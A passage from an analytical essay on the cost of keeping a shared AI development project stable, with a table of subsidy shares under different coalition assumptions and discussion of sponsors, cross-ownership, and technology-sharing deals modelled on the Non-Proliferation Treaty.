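Suppose the joint value is $100 billion a year. This round number is an illustration, not an estimate, since the members of a shared project would be dividing future profits and perhaps military power. For comparison, Abecassis and colleagues expected US companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

| Assumption | Subsidy as a share of the joint value | The same share of $100 billion a year |
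|---|---|---|
| Five similar developers, any three could earn 70% | 17% | $17 billion |
| Any three of five win with new chips from one supplier, or earn 30% without | 20% | $20 billion |
| Three leaders, any two could win everything | 50% | $50 billion |
| Five similar developers, any three could win everything | 67% | $67 billion |
| A leader with four followers | 75% | $75 billion |
| A party that no group can do without | 0 | 0 |

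The budget in CFG's blueprint comes to about €10–12 billion a year. On this scale, even the smallest subsidy above zero would cost more each year than building and running that institution, because the sponsor has to match the profits members could make elsewhere.

### Who could pay

If the members are companies, a government could be the sponsor. It might pay in cash, guaranteed purchases or cheap electricity, as long as a company that left would lose that support.

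A project of states has no obvious outside sponsor, because the richest states would be members or rivals. Money that members put in is not an outside payment. In Forethought's draft treaty, the founders invest in proportion to their shares, which pays for the data centres but adds nothing to the gains they divide. The treaty also gives 10% of the shares to non-members that agree to stop training frontier models. Forethought intends this to give them a reason not to race the project or steal its models. It could lower the risk that the members face, but it leaves them with less to share.

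Shared ownership might replace some of the outside money. Suppose each of five developers owned a fifth of every AI venture that any of them started. If three left, they would keep 60% of what they earned and owe the other 40% to the two who stayed. This meets the k/n test for groups of every size, even if the group that leaves wins everything, so the project would need no subsidy. Bostrom's model would spread ownership widely, but the shares have to belong to the other members to have this effect. Shares held by outside investors would not work if they took the same percentage of the joint project and of a breakaway one. Competition authorities might object to rivals owning so much of one another, and a government that took over a breakaway company could refuse to pay its foreign shareholders.

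### Whether the payments could finance an exit

The cost of stability is defined for a fixed value of leaving, but members could use the subsidy to raise that value. In the case where three of five developers could leave with 70% of the joint value, a 17% subsidy gives any three of them 10 percentage points more than their equal share of 60%. Suppose the sponsor pays every year, the developers save this extra money, and each dollar saved adds a dollar to what they could earn by leaving. After a year, three developers could leave with 80%, and the subsidy rises to 33%. Any three then receive 20 points more than their equal share. If they save that too, they could leave with 100% a year later, and the subsidy reaches 67%.

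In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a related problem with a leader and a laggard in a technology race. If the leader pays the laggard a lump sum to stop, the laggard can take the money and continue. Regular payments also fail, because the leader has no reason to keep paying once the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start.

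The draft proposes that the leader share some of its technology with the laggard. This keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a reason to keep its promise. The draft compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states receive help with civilian nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons. When the prize for winning is large, the deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

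For a project with several members, sharing technology has a drawback that cash in a conditional account does not. Members who leave cannot give back what they have learned, so the knowledge that protects them from a leader's broken promise also raises what they could earn without the project. Hausenloy and colleagues would limit this by dividing the research into separate compartments and barring scientists who leave from working on similar projects. Giving members access to computers in the sponsor's own data centres would be safer, since the sponsor can cut it off on the day a member leaves.
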